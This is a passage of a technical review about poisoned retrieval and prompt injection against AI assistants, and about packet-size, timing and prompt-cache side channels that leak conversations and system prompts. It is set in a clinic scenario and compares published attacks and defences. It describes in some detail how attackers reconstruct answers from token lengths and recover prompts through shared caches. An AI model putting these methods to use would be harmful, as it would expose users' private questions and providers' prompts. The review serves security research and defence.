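Many published filters look effective because they were tested on attacks that are easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's planted texts, for example, repeat the target question. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only that question, the retriever still chose 93% of the texts, but the miss rate of their version of a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%, which suggests that the filter had relied heavily on the repeated question. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they examined used planted texts that contained the target question.

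The researchers saw the same problem on medical documents. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and discards suspicious ones, caught every planted text in its first stage. After the researchers padded the texts to a normal length with shuffled words, that stage missed 83% of them.

Filters also remove harmless documents. Across the researchers' four collections, TrustRAG's first stage discarded 24% of them, and a filter that looks for contradictions discarded 42%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report this rate for the settings they recommended, so a reader can't tell whether those filters would leave the clinic with a usable index.

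Other defences compare the documents with what the model learned in training. One of them, AstuteRAG, cut the success rates of all five one-document attacks on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%. But GPT-5.2 had probably learned many of the answers in training, so it could check the planted text against them. It wouldn't have learned the clinic's internal protocols. *CamoDocs* reports a similar weakness in TrustRAG, which made attacks less successful but also made the system much less useful when the answers existed only in the documents.

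Telling the model to be careful has mixed results. Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt of a small Llama model, and the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61%. Zhurekbay and colleagues got a better result on GPT-5.2 with InstructRAG, which also adds sceptical instructions. It cut the success rate of direct-instruction attacks from 92% to 16%. On the much smaller Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of the denial attack only from 89% to 86%. A warning may therefore help mainly when the model is capable enough to act on it.

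### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), limits a planted document's influence without needing to identify it. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer, whereas in ordinary retrieval it can cause the model to disregard all the other passages.

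A simple majority vote with one passage per group shows how this can lead to a guarantee. (RobustRAG's own methods of combining answers are more complicated, since two correct answers may use different words.) Let v be the number of retrieved passages that give the correct answer before the attack, and m the largest number of planted passages that can enter the top five. In the worst case, the planted passages replace m of the correct ones and all vote for the same false answer. If the genuine passages cast no other wrong votes, the correct answer wins whenever

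v − m > m, or v > 2m

If all five genuine passages state the correct dose, the vote still gives that dose with two planted texts, however persuasive they are, but not with three. If only two of the five state the dose, even one planted text could force a tie. The guarantee therefore depends on the clinic limiting the number of planted texts some other way, for example by allowing only one passage from each source into the top five.

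Tests show how much that limit matters. Dahal and Xiong tried a version of RobustRAG that combines answers by their keywords. On Natural Questions, 23% of the clear-cut answers supported the false claim when one text was planted, and 57% did when five were planted. A separate detector that checked retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted text and none with five.

Of the defences Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, RobustRAG was the most consistent against a single poisoned document, although attacks still succeeded 3–44% of the time. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it reduced the success rates of the five attacks from 50–89% to 16–20%. The attacks' different styles of persuasion made almost no difference once RobustRAG was in place, which is what the method is designed to achieve. Whether an attack still succeeded probably depended on the question, because for some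 questions few genuine passages contain the answer.

The main drawback is that the model can't combine facts from different groups. HotpotQA includes questions that need facts from more than one document, and attacks against RobustRAG succeeded most often there, at rates of 34–39% for Mistral-7B. The clinic would have similar trouble if one passage gave the dose and another explained how to adjust it for weak kidneys. The model also has to write several answers for each question, which makes the assistant slower or more expensive.

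Stricter defences can refuse many questions. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) controls how information from documents reaches the final answer and declines to answer when it lacks enough trusted evidence. It cut average attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. But it answered only 60% of ordinary questions, and 78–86% of those answers were correct, so it answered about half of all questions correctly. The undefended system answered every question and got 53% right. For questions about doses, the clinic might reasonably prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

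### Separating instructions from data, and where filters help

Developers can also mark retrieved text as data and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This is a sensible defence against attacks such as EchoLeak, and Microsoft says it separates users' instructions from outside content. But it can't stop the assistant from repeating a false dose, because the assistant is supposed to use the facts in the documents. It also isn't reliable enough to be the only protection for private data. The clinic can limit the damage by blocking the assistant from loading images from outside addresses and requiring approval before it sends anything out.

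Prompt-level filters help most with planted instructions, if they check text after it is retrieved. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This search should catch many of the current buttons but would miss those with different wording. A filter can also check notes before the assistant saves them, and the assistant can ask the user to confirm any note that came from a web page.

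An output filter could help with false facts if it had a reliable source to check them against. For the blood thinner, the application could look up the permitted range in a drug database that the attacker can't edit and block any answer that gives a dose outside it. This check would miss a false dose that is within the range but wrong for this patient, so the nurse should still open the cited guideline.

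## What packet sizes and timing reveal about encrypted conversations

Whoever runs the clinic's Wi-Fi may learn something about the nurse's question from the size and timing of the encrypted packets, even if every document in the clinic's index is genuine. Prompt-level defences don't help, because the nurse's text is harmless and the observer doesn't send any text to the system.

### Why encryption hides words but not their lengths

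Websites and chat services normally encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. Modern TLS scrambles data without changing its length, apart from a fixed addition:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

Streaming makes this leak much larger. If the server sends each token in its own packet, each packet's size reveals the length of one token.

Suppose the assistant's answer begins "Reduce the dose." A token usually includes the space before the word. If each word is one token and each packet carries 100 bytes of other data (an invented figure), the observer sees this:

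| Token | "Reduce" | " the" | " dose" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size (bytes) | 106 | 104 | 105 | 101 |

An observer who has used the same service knows the overhead and can subtract it, which leaves the token lengths 6, 4, 5 and 1. In 2024, some services sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the difference in size between consecutive packets gives the same lengths.

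"Double the dose." also gives 6, 4, 5, 1, so the observer can't tell from the lengths alone which advice the nurse received. The number of possibilities grows quickly with sentence length. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says a woman has one four-letter thing and one five-letter thing. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so there are at least 796,400 ways to complete it.

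### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues trained language models to translate token lengths into English, which narrowed down the possible texts. This can work because AI assistants' answers are fairly predictable, especially their opening sentences, and anyone can collect thousands of these answers to train on.

The researchers first split the token lengths into rough sentences at the one-character tokens, which are almost certainly punctuation marks because even the word "a" normally comes with a space. One model then guessed the opening sentence, and a second model guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context.

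In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, according to the paper's summary. Those figures cover only the opening segment of each answer. For whole answers, the rates were 5.5% and 38%.

The test for inferring a topic was also lenient. The researchers counted a guess as a success when its similarity to the original scored above 0.5. For example, one original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function, and a guess that it can harm sleep patterns scored 0.66. An observer would learn that the user had asked about alcohol but would be wrong about the medical problem.

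The attack depended heavily on training examples from the target. Training the attack's model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers cut the success rate on opening segments from 55% to 5%. On OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs, the attack found the topic of 18% of openings, compared with 38% on the ChatGPT website at quiet times.

### How a small model's guesses affect timing

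Timing can reveal the content of an encrypted conversation even if packet sizes don't. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts upcoming tokens and a large model checks them. This is faster because the large model can check several tokens at once but must generate them one at a time.

In each round, the small model proposes a few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, where the large model supplies its own token.

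As an invented example, suppose the small model proposes five tokens at 5 milliseconds each, and the large model takes 50 milliseconds to check them. Each round then lasts 75 milliseconds. If all five guesses are right, the round adds five tokens to the answer, an average of 15 milliseconds each. If the first guess is wrong, it adds only one. A standard warning that the small model can predict therefore arrives in quick bursts, while an unusual drug name slows the answer down.

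Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, looked for this effect in OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy ones twice as fast. The researchers could exploit this difference without knowing which technique OpenAI was using.

On the ChatGPT website, researchers distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, where guessing would be right half the time. They also identified the user's language from a list of ten about 49% of the time. Both ChatGPT tests used packet sizes as well as timing. On open-weight models with various speed-up techniques, the researchers distinguished medical from programming conversations 90–99.8% of the time after observing ten messages.

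When the researchers first tried to tell which of two known prompts a user had sent to Claude 3 Opus, they were right only 60% of the time because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token added about 150 bytes, so they could count the tokens in each packet from its size. After they used these counts to correct the timing, their accuracy rose to 100%. Grouping tokens therefore doesn't hide their timing if packet size reveals how many tokens are in each group.

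Timing attacks can also stop working over time. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The attack on Claude worked equally well throughout the month.

An attacker who can add text to the user's prompt can learn much more than one who can only watch the Wi-Fi. In a test on open-weight models, Carlini and Nasr added questions about a secret number. The large model usually answered these questions correctly and the small one didn't. The delay before the second token showed whether the large model had rejected the small model's answer, which revealed a digit of the number.

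*Speedbumps* (2026), which is mainly about slowing AI services down, still describes accepted and rejected guesses as a possible side channel. In one of the three papers that Schneier collected, researchers extracted text from a confidential datastore used for prediction, at more than 25 tokens a second.

### Whisper Leak: looking for a single topic

An observer may need to know only the topic of a conversation, not what the answers say. A government, for example, could use the topic to find people who ask about a banned subject. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic.

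The two researchers, both at Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They wrote 100 phrasings of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They inserted extra spaces to make every prompt unique, because shared prefix caches can change response times.

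The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier, holding back 20 of the 100 phrasings to test them on unfamiliar wording. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads the packets in order. The third is a version of BERT, an existing language model, that the researchers adapted to read packet sizes and delays as words.

Two quantities describe how well such a classifier works. Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about money laundering. The researchers combined them into a score for which 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. These are some of their results, with the precision that they projected for one money-laundering conversation among 10,000 others:

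| Model and host | Best score | Tokens per packet (estimated) | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 6.0 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 17.7 | 1.0% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 2.2 | 0.1% |

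Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. The paper says above 98%, but only 12 scores in its table are that high. GPT-4o mini leaked more from OpenAI's servers than from Microsoft's, so leakage depends on how a company runs a model as well as on the model itself. Batching (sending several tokens in one packet) doesn't explain all of the variation. Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token per packet but scored only 77.5%.

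Packet sizes alone were usually enough, while timing alone gave an average score of about 70%. No classifier was best for every model. On Llama 4 Scout, for example, the LSTM scored 70% and BERT nearly 98%, so a provider that tests its service against only one classifier could badly underestimate the leak.

### How many false alarms would there be?

The researchers projected 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains this as an observer catching some of the target conversations with "no false alarms", but the experiment was far too small to establish that.

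With one target conversation among 10,000 others,

precision = r ÷ (r + 10,000f)

Here r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. At 20% recall, half of the flags are right only if 10,000f is 0.2, which makes f 0.00002. That allows only one false flag per 50,000 unrelated conversations, and the researchers had only 11,716.

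The number of unrelated conversations used for testing was smaller still. McDonald and Bar Or don't state it, but their projections imply it. For four models, the projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a false-positive rate of about one in 2,346. A fifth of 11,716 is 2,343, so they almost certainly tested on 2,343 unrelated conversations, and the 10.5% comes from a single false alarm, without which the projection would have been 100%.

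A test with no mistakes doesn't mean that the classifier never makes any. By the statistical rule of three, zero errors in n trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as about 3/n:

3 ÷ 2,343 = 0.00128

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 10,000 × 0.00128) = 0.015

A classifier with a reported precision of 100% could therefore have a true precision as low as 1.5%. Among a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, the observer would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag up to 1,280. If the classifiers had made no mistakes on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, their precision could still be as low as 7%. Showing that precision is at least 50% would take about 150,000 unrelated conversations with no false alarms.

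The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. They covered subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and job interviews. The researchers didn't deliberately include questions similar to the target, such as whether tax evasion is a crime, and the answers to those might produce much the same network traffic. Both the paper and Microsoft's post warn that the projections go beyond the data and that real traffic could give different results.

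The attack could still work well against a small group that often discusses the target topic. If one in ten of the group's conversations is about that topic, the same error rate of 0.00128 gives 95% precision at 20% recall. An observer can also wait until a user is flagged twice. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about the topic twice, everyone else has two unrelated conversations, and errors are independent. Requiring two flags would then raise the worst-case precision from 1.5% to about 71%, but catch only 4% of the targets. In practice, errors may not be independent, because someone who asks one similar but harmless question may well ask another.

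More data would also help the observer. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, and all three classifiers improved as the number of training conversations grew. The results are strong evidence that encrypted traffic reveals topics, but they don't show that anyone could find a rare topic in a whole country's traffic without wrongly flagging many other conversations.

### NetEcho: recovering both sides of a conversation

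Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover the user's question as well as the answer. The attacker first uses the victim's application as an ordinary customer would and builds a database of conversations and the traffic they produce. After recording the victim's traffic, the attacker finds the most similar traffic in the database, and a language model writes an answer that fits both the matching conversations and the victim's packet sizes.

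Another model then guesses the question. The attacker sends the guess to the application and compares the new traffic with the victim's. If the new traffic is a closer match than the earlier examples, the attacker adds it to the database and repeats the process. A curious colleague at the clinic could do this because they already have an account.

On average, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. It recovered 65% of the answers and 80% of the questions in medical conversations, and 80% of the answers and 55% of the questions in legal ones. But the medical questions followed a set form, in which the model had to choose the disease that best matched a patient's symptoms from a list, so part of the recovered text may be wording that many of the questions shared. The nurse's own question would probably be harder to recover.

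The researchers also measured how often they could identify the topic from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Traffic observed | Defence | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | One to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | About two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
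| Another developer's chatbot, built on GPT | OpenAI's batching, which doesn't reach the user | 92% | 89% |
| A chatbot on an open-weight model | Padding at the model server, which doesn't reach the user | 92% | 90% |

The last two rows matter most for the clinic. The commercial provider may group or pad the tokens it sends to the clinic's application, but the application unpacks them and may stream them to the nurse's browser one at a time. Someone watching the clinic's Wi-Fi then sees the stream without the grouping or padding.

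Timing revealed much less on GPT-4o than Carlini and Nasr's results suggest. Using only the number of tokens that arrived together, Zhang and colleagues identified 73% of the medical topics on DeepSeek but 11% on GPT-4o, barely better than guessing.

Of seven common ways to deploy a model, the only one they considered fully defended was a provider's own chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that groups tokens and pads packets to a fixed size of several thousand bytes. They didn't attack that setup, so their results are evidence only against partial defences.

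### Identifying the model and the type of task

The traffic may also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models. According to the paper's summary, their classifiers identified the model 97.7% of the time and the category of the prompt 76.7% of the time. The classifiers also identified what teams of AI agents were working on up to 90.7% of the time.

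The main results in the body of the paper are lower, at 95.7% for the model, 67.4% for the prompt category from the answer's traffic alone, and 85–86% for the agents' task. There were six prompt categories, including mathematics, programming and summarising, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Using only the size of the user's request gave 52% accuracy for the category, because some types of prompt were much longer than others. The researchers therefore put more weight on the answer's traffic, which an attacker could still use if all prompts were the same length.

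The 60,000 conversations came from only 60 prompts, ten in each category, each sent to every model 100 times. The classifier always chose from a short list that contained the right answer, whereas a real observer would encounter prompts outside the six categories and models that aren't on the list. Accuracy fell modestly, from 98.5% to 92%, when the number of possible models rose from five to 20, but those 20 are still only a small part of what people use.

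The models were also small, at roughly 3–15 billion weights, and the researchers ran them on their own server. A commercial service handles many customers at once, so its traffic may be noisier. Some of the clues may have come from the serving software instead of the text. For example, the smallest burst of data in each answer barely varied for a given model, and Pouryousef and colleagues suggest it could be a record the server adds.

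For teams of agents, a classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement was right 83% of the time, but accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained it on teams with a central planner and tested it on teams without one, or the reverse. An observer watching a single agent could identify the team's task 67–78% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If the clinic used a team of agents, an observer might not need to see all of their traffic.

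### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked less well than on many other models. The scores have the same meaning as in the earlier table.

| Defence | What it does | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds meaningless text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
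| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Sends fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

They tested padding on real traffic from Microsoft's servers, and simulated the other two defences on recordings of OpenAI's traffic.

Those gains look small but may matter a lot when the target topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against Microsoft's copy of GPT-4o mini, but its projected precision at 20% recall was 1.5%, or about 66 false alarms for every correct flag. A defence that brings a score down to around 93% could therefore make mass surveillance impractical, though an observer watching a small group would need far less precision. This gives some support to Microsoft's view that its padding removes the practical risk, although the company is judging its own product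 against attacks it knows about.

Batching worked better on most of the other models tested, and putting five tokens in each packet removed most of the risk. The effect of injecting packets varied more. When the classifier used only packet sizes, injection cut its score from 90% to 72% on Grok 3 mini but made no real difference to its score on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Random padding probably still leaks some information because it doesn't change packet timing and its effects partly average out over a long answer. Padding every packet to the same size gives stronger protection because it hides word lengths. This uses more data, but grouping tokens first reduces the number of packets to pad.

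Sending packets at a constant rate hides the timing. The server sends one token at each fixed interval, or an empty message if no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr estimated the added bandwidth and delay for two rates. A token every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but uses 50–300% more bandwidth, because many of the messages are empty. A token every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to the bandwidth and delays each token by about 4–13 milliseconds. Few readers would notice a delay that short, so the slower rate seems the better choice for a chat window. The empty messages also need to be the same size as the real ones, or an observer can identify and ignore them.

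A service can also send each answer in one piece instead of streaming it. This hides the lengths of individual tokens but not the answer's total size or response time. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research that inferred the target language of a translation from the total response time.

### Which providers have adopted these defences

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' applications, added random padding in March 2024 after Weiss and colleagues disclosed their attack. OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August 2025 in response to Whisper Leak. Mistral did the same in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each piece of the answer, and Mistral's fix has a similar effect. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several hadn't replied by November 2025.

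Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens when McDonald and Bar Or ran their tests, probably to send fewer messages rather than to protect privacy. Zhang and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots grouped and padded their tokens, but that only Cloudflare openly claimed to use padding in its programming interface. That conflicts with OpenAI's August fix, perhaps because the researchers collected their traffic before it. These accounts are about a year old, and providers may have changed their systems since.

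Users can do a little to protect themselves. Microsoft suggests avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choosing a provider that has added protection, turning off streaming, or using a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. A VPN makes it harder for the Wi-Fi's owner to tell which service someone is using, but it doesn't necessarily hide packet sizes and timing, which the VPN company can also record.

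The clinic can't leave padding to the commercial provider, because its own application sends the answers to the nurse's browser. Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building chat applications don't support padding, so the developers would have to add it themselves. Since most answers about doses are short, it may be simpler to wait until each answer is complete and pad it to one of a few standard sizes, though the nurse would wait a few seconds longer for the first word.

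## What other customers can learn from shared caches and processors

Another customer of the clinic's commercial provider can learn something about the nurse's question by timing the answers to their own requests. An answer arrives sooner if the server has recently processed the same text for somebody else. The customer can do this from a different continent, without watching the clinic's traffic.

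### Why two prompts can share work only from the first token

For every token it reads, a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, the model uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from those tokens' values. The server holds these lists in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer. With a prefix cache, it also keeps them after the answer ends, in case another prompt begins the same way.

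Each token's key and value depend on every token before it. Suppose one prompt begins "Patient 4417 takes warfarin" and another begins "Patient 4418 takes warfarin". The last two words are the same, but they follow different numbers, so their keys and values differ. The server can reuse only its work on the text before the number.

The popular inference server vLLM divides prompts into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and labels each block with a hash:

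h₀ = H(first 16 tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

Each label includes the one before it, so changing one token changes the labels of its block and every later block. By default, labels don't identify the customer, so when two customers send the same opening, they get the same labels and the server reuses the work it did for one to serve the other. SGLang, another inference server, stores prompts in a tree and can match them token by token.

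### What a fast answer reveals

The time to first token consists mostly of waiting in a queue and reading the prompt. On a quiet server it is roughly

T = a + b × (L − m)

Here L is the prompt's length in tokens, m is the number of tokens the server can reuse, b is the time to read one token, and a is a fixed overhead. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this on an Nvidia A100 GPU running a model with 7 billion weights. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. These times come from the server's own counters and exclude network delays.

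Suppose the clinic's application begins each prompt with the patient's number, followed by about 2,100 tokens of standard instructions. Another customer of the same service knows the instructions and wants to find out whether a certain patient came in today, so they send the same opening with that patient's number. An answer in about 33 milliseconds means somebody recently asked about the patient, and one in about 150 milliseconds means probably nobody did.

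Checking one guess takes one request, and checking a list of 1,000 known patients takes 1,000. Finding an unknown eight-digit number could take 100 million requests, or 116 days at ten per second. The cache entry would be gone by then, since providers keep entries for a few minutes to a few days. But if the attacker knows all but four of the digits, 10,000 requests are enough, which takes about 17 minutes.

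The order of the prompt strongly affects how easily an attacker can detect a correct guess. If the instructions come first and the patient's number comes last, a wrong guess still reuses nearly all the cached work. The right number reuses only one more block, which saves about 1 millisecond at Addagada's speeds, and ordinary network delays would probably hide that difference. Addagada argues that confirming a known value takes one request whatever the block size, but this seems practical only when plenty of predictable text follows the value.

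Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own request puts the guess in the cache. The second attempt is then fast whether or not the guess was right, so the attacker has to force the entry out or wait for it to expire.

Server load also weakens the timing signal. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) sent requests to several models at increasing rates. As the server got busier, queueing took up more of the response time, until reused and new prompts could no longer be told apart. The difference in response time was largest with long shared openings, large models and slower GPUs. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, processed new text so quickly that caching made almost no visible difference.

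### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. Nobody else would have sent those letters, so any speedup had to come from the first account's request. The researchers compared 250 of these response times with 250 from entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

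The researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI and Azure did so only for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached work only within a customer's organisation, which matched their documentation.

Eight is an undercount, because DeepSeek openly cached prompts but its response times didn't show it. The sharing was sometimes hard to exploit, though. The researchers detected it after a single request from the first account at three of the seven providers, after five requests at two, and after 25 at OpenAI and Azure, which probably spread requests over several servers with separate caches. In one run of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six answers came back in 32–39 milliseconds and the rest took at least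 76. A text that someone had sent only once would have been hard to detect at OpenAI or Azure.

The researchers notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Amazon's Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project, while Anthropic has switched from separating them by organisation to separating them by workspace, a smaller unit.

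vLLM still shares its cache among everyone who uses the server unless the operator changes a setting. Its developers added that setting after the disclosure of the leak as CVE-2025-46570. The clinic's own server may therefore let one member of staff test what another has asked.

### How a gateway can undo the separation

A provider that separates caches by organisation has to know which organisation each request comes from. OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, normally sends its users' requests to model providers with its own credentials, so the requests all appear to come from one organisation.

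Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested what happens to the cache. The experiments ran in November and December 2025 and covered one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When two accounts used a provider directly, neither could detect the other's prompts. Through OpenRouter's default credentials, there was some sharing at all three:

| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter users |
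|---|---|
| Groq | Every response that gave a count of cached tokens showed reuse of the other user's text |
| Fireworks | Average time to first token fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds |
| OpenAI | 4.8% of responses reported reuse |

At Groq and OpenAI, the attacker wouldn't need to time responses, because the response includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Providers include this number so that customers can check their discounts, and delaying fast responses would not hide it.

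The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after receiving access. The study covers only three models, and OpenRouter may have changed its system since. The same problem could affect any gateway that pools its users under one key. KeyPooling, a study listed by Promptfoo, found reuse between customers in five gateway set-ups deliberately built to pool them this way. The clinic's gateway library avoids the problem by attaching the clinic's own key.

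### From detecting a prompt to recovering it

Instead of guessing the whole opening, an attacker could try to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, by testing every likely next token, keeping the one that the server has cached, and repeating. Gu and colleagues report that they tried this and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and a single mistake ruins every later guess. At Addagada's speeds, caching one more token saves about 0.06 milliseconds. Fahey nevertheless writes that Gu and colleagues showed the attack to be feasible on major providers.

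The attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) succeeded under easier conditions. The attacker targeted the system prompt of a chatbot running on SGLang and had access to the chatbot over a local network. The attacker first used the chatbot normally, which put the system prompt in the cache, then sent guesses directly to the model and timed them. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack also relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect and on clearing the cache between measurements, and it needed more than 200 measurements per token. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives an average of 113 requests per token and a success rate of 89%. Even at the lower figure, recovering a 100-token system prompt would take about 11,300 requests.

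PromptPeek, the attack in *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), can work without precise timing. SGLang can prioritize waiting requests that reuse the most cached text, so the attacker submits many guesses together and looks at the order in which the answers return (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). Chu and colleagues list success rates of 99% for recovering a user's input, 98% for the template around it and 95% for a whole prompt, at 148–306 requests per token. The attack needs a server that shares its cache between users and prioritizes requests by how much cached text they reuse.

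The order in which answers come back can leak information even when the time differences are tiny. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reproduced a timing attack and an order attack on three models. The timing attack identified the first token of a hidden name 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion weights, but only 6% of the time on one with 1.8 billion. The order attack recovered 68–82% of the tokens it targeted, and model size made little difference. Their server handled one request at a time, which gives the attacker unusually clean measurements.

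Forms are easier to attack than free text. With 16-token blocks and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an attacker who knows nothing about the next block faces about 10⁸³ possibilities. If the block is a standard sentence with one blank, they only have to try the values that could fill the blank. Addagada cites an attack called InputSnatch that recovered the disease from structured medical prompts 62% of the time under realistic limits on requests, but recovered the description of symptoms only 13.5% of the time.

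### Defences that trade speed for privacy

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM does this by mixing a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the hash of the first block, so the same text has different labels for different customers. This removes the signal completely, but the server has to read the same public instructions again for every customer. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2–9% on a model with 13 billion weights and 8–39% on one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang measured increases of 44–46% on their 14-billion-weight model.

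Four newer designs try to recover some of that speed:

| Defence | What it does | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Shares only text that its detectors consider harmless | Up to 41% less delay than separate caches | Private text that the detectors miss |
| CacheSolidarity | Stops sharing beyond an opening once two customers have used it | First token within 5–10% of full sharing | Secrets in the first block and correct first guesses |
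| KVGov | Shares standard instructions and salts everything after them | About 7% of the caching benefit (estimated) | Anything private placed before the boundary |
| Mirage | Delays answers when someone seems to be guessing | 150 milliseconds normally, 418 under attack | The first guess |

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, treats all new text as private until it has passed a check. Simple rules detect things like phone numbers, a small language model detects less obvious personal details, and the main model decides doubtful cases. Pennas and colleagues built their own version because SafeKV's code wasn't public, and found that it protected 97% of prompts in four collections. It missed indirect clues that a clinic would want to protect, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". The small model was also slow when it shared a GPU with the main one. It took 2.6 seconds on average, and nobody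 else could reuse the text during that time.

**CacheSolidarity** records who first created each cached block, without analysing what the text means. When a second customer reuses a block, the system flags it, and from then on other customers can't reuse someone else's text beyond that point. This protected 96% of the same prompts. The system can also switch itself off when the server is too busy for timing to reveal anything. That saves work but could leave the server open to an order attack such as PromptPeek, because busy servers still have to order requests. Administrators can avoid this by keeping the protection on all the time.

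KVGov, Addagada's cache-governance system, can apply the salt where prompts begin to differ instead of at the start. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of sharing with 2,000 tokens of shared instructions and 119 private ones, and 63% with 1,500 shared tokens. Nobody has measured this version on a real server, and vLLM's salt can't yet start partway through a prompt. In Addagada's simulations, the attacks' success rate falls from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated PromptPeek also works by timing, unlike the original. The argument for salting is that an attacker without the secret can't reproduce the hash.

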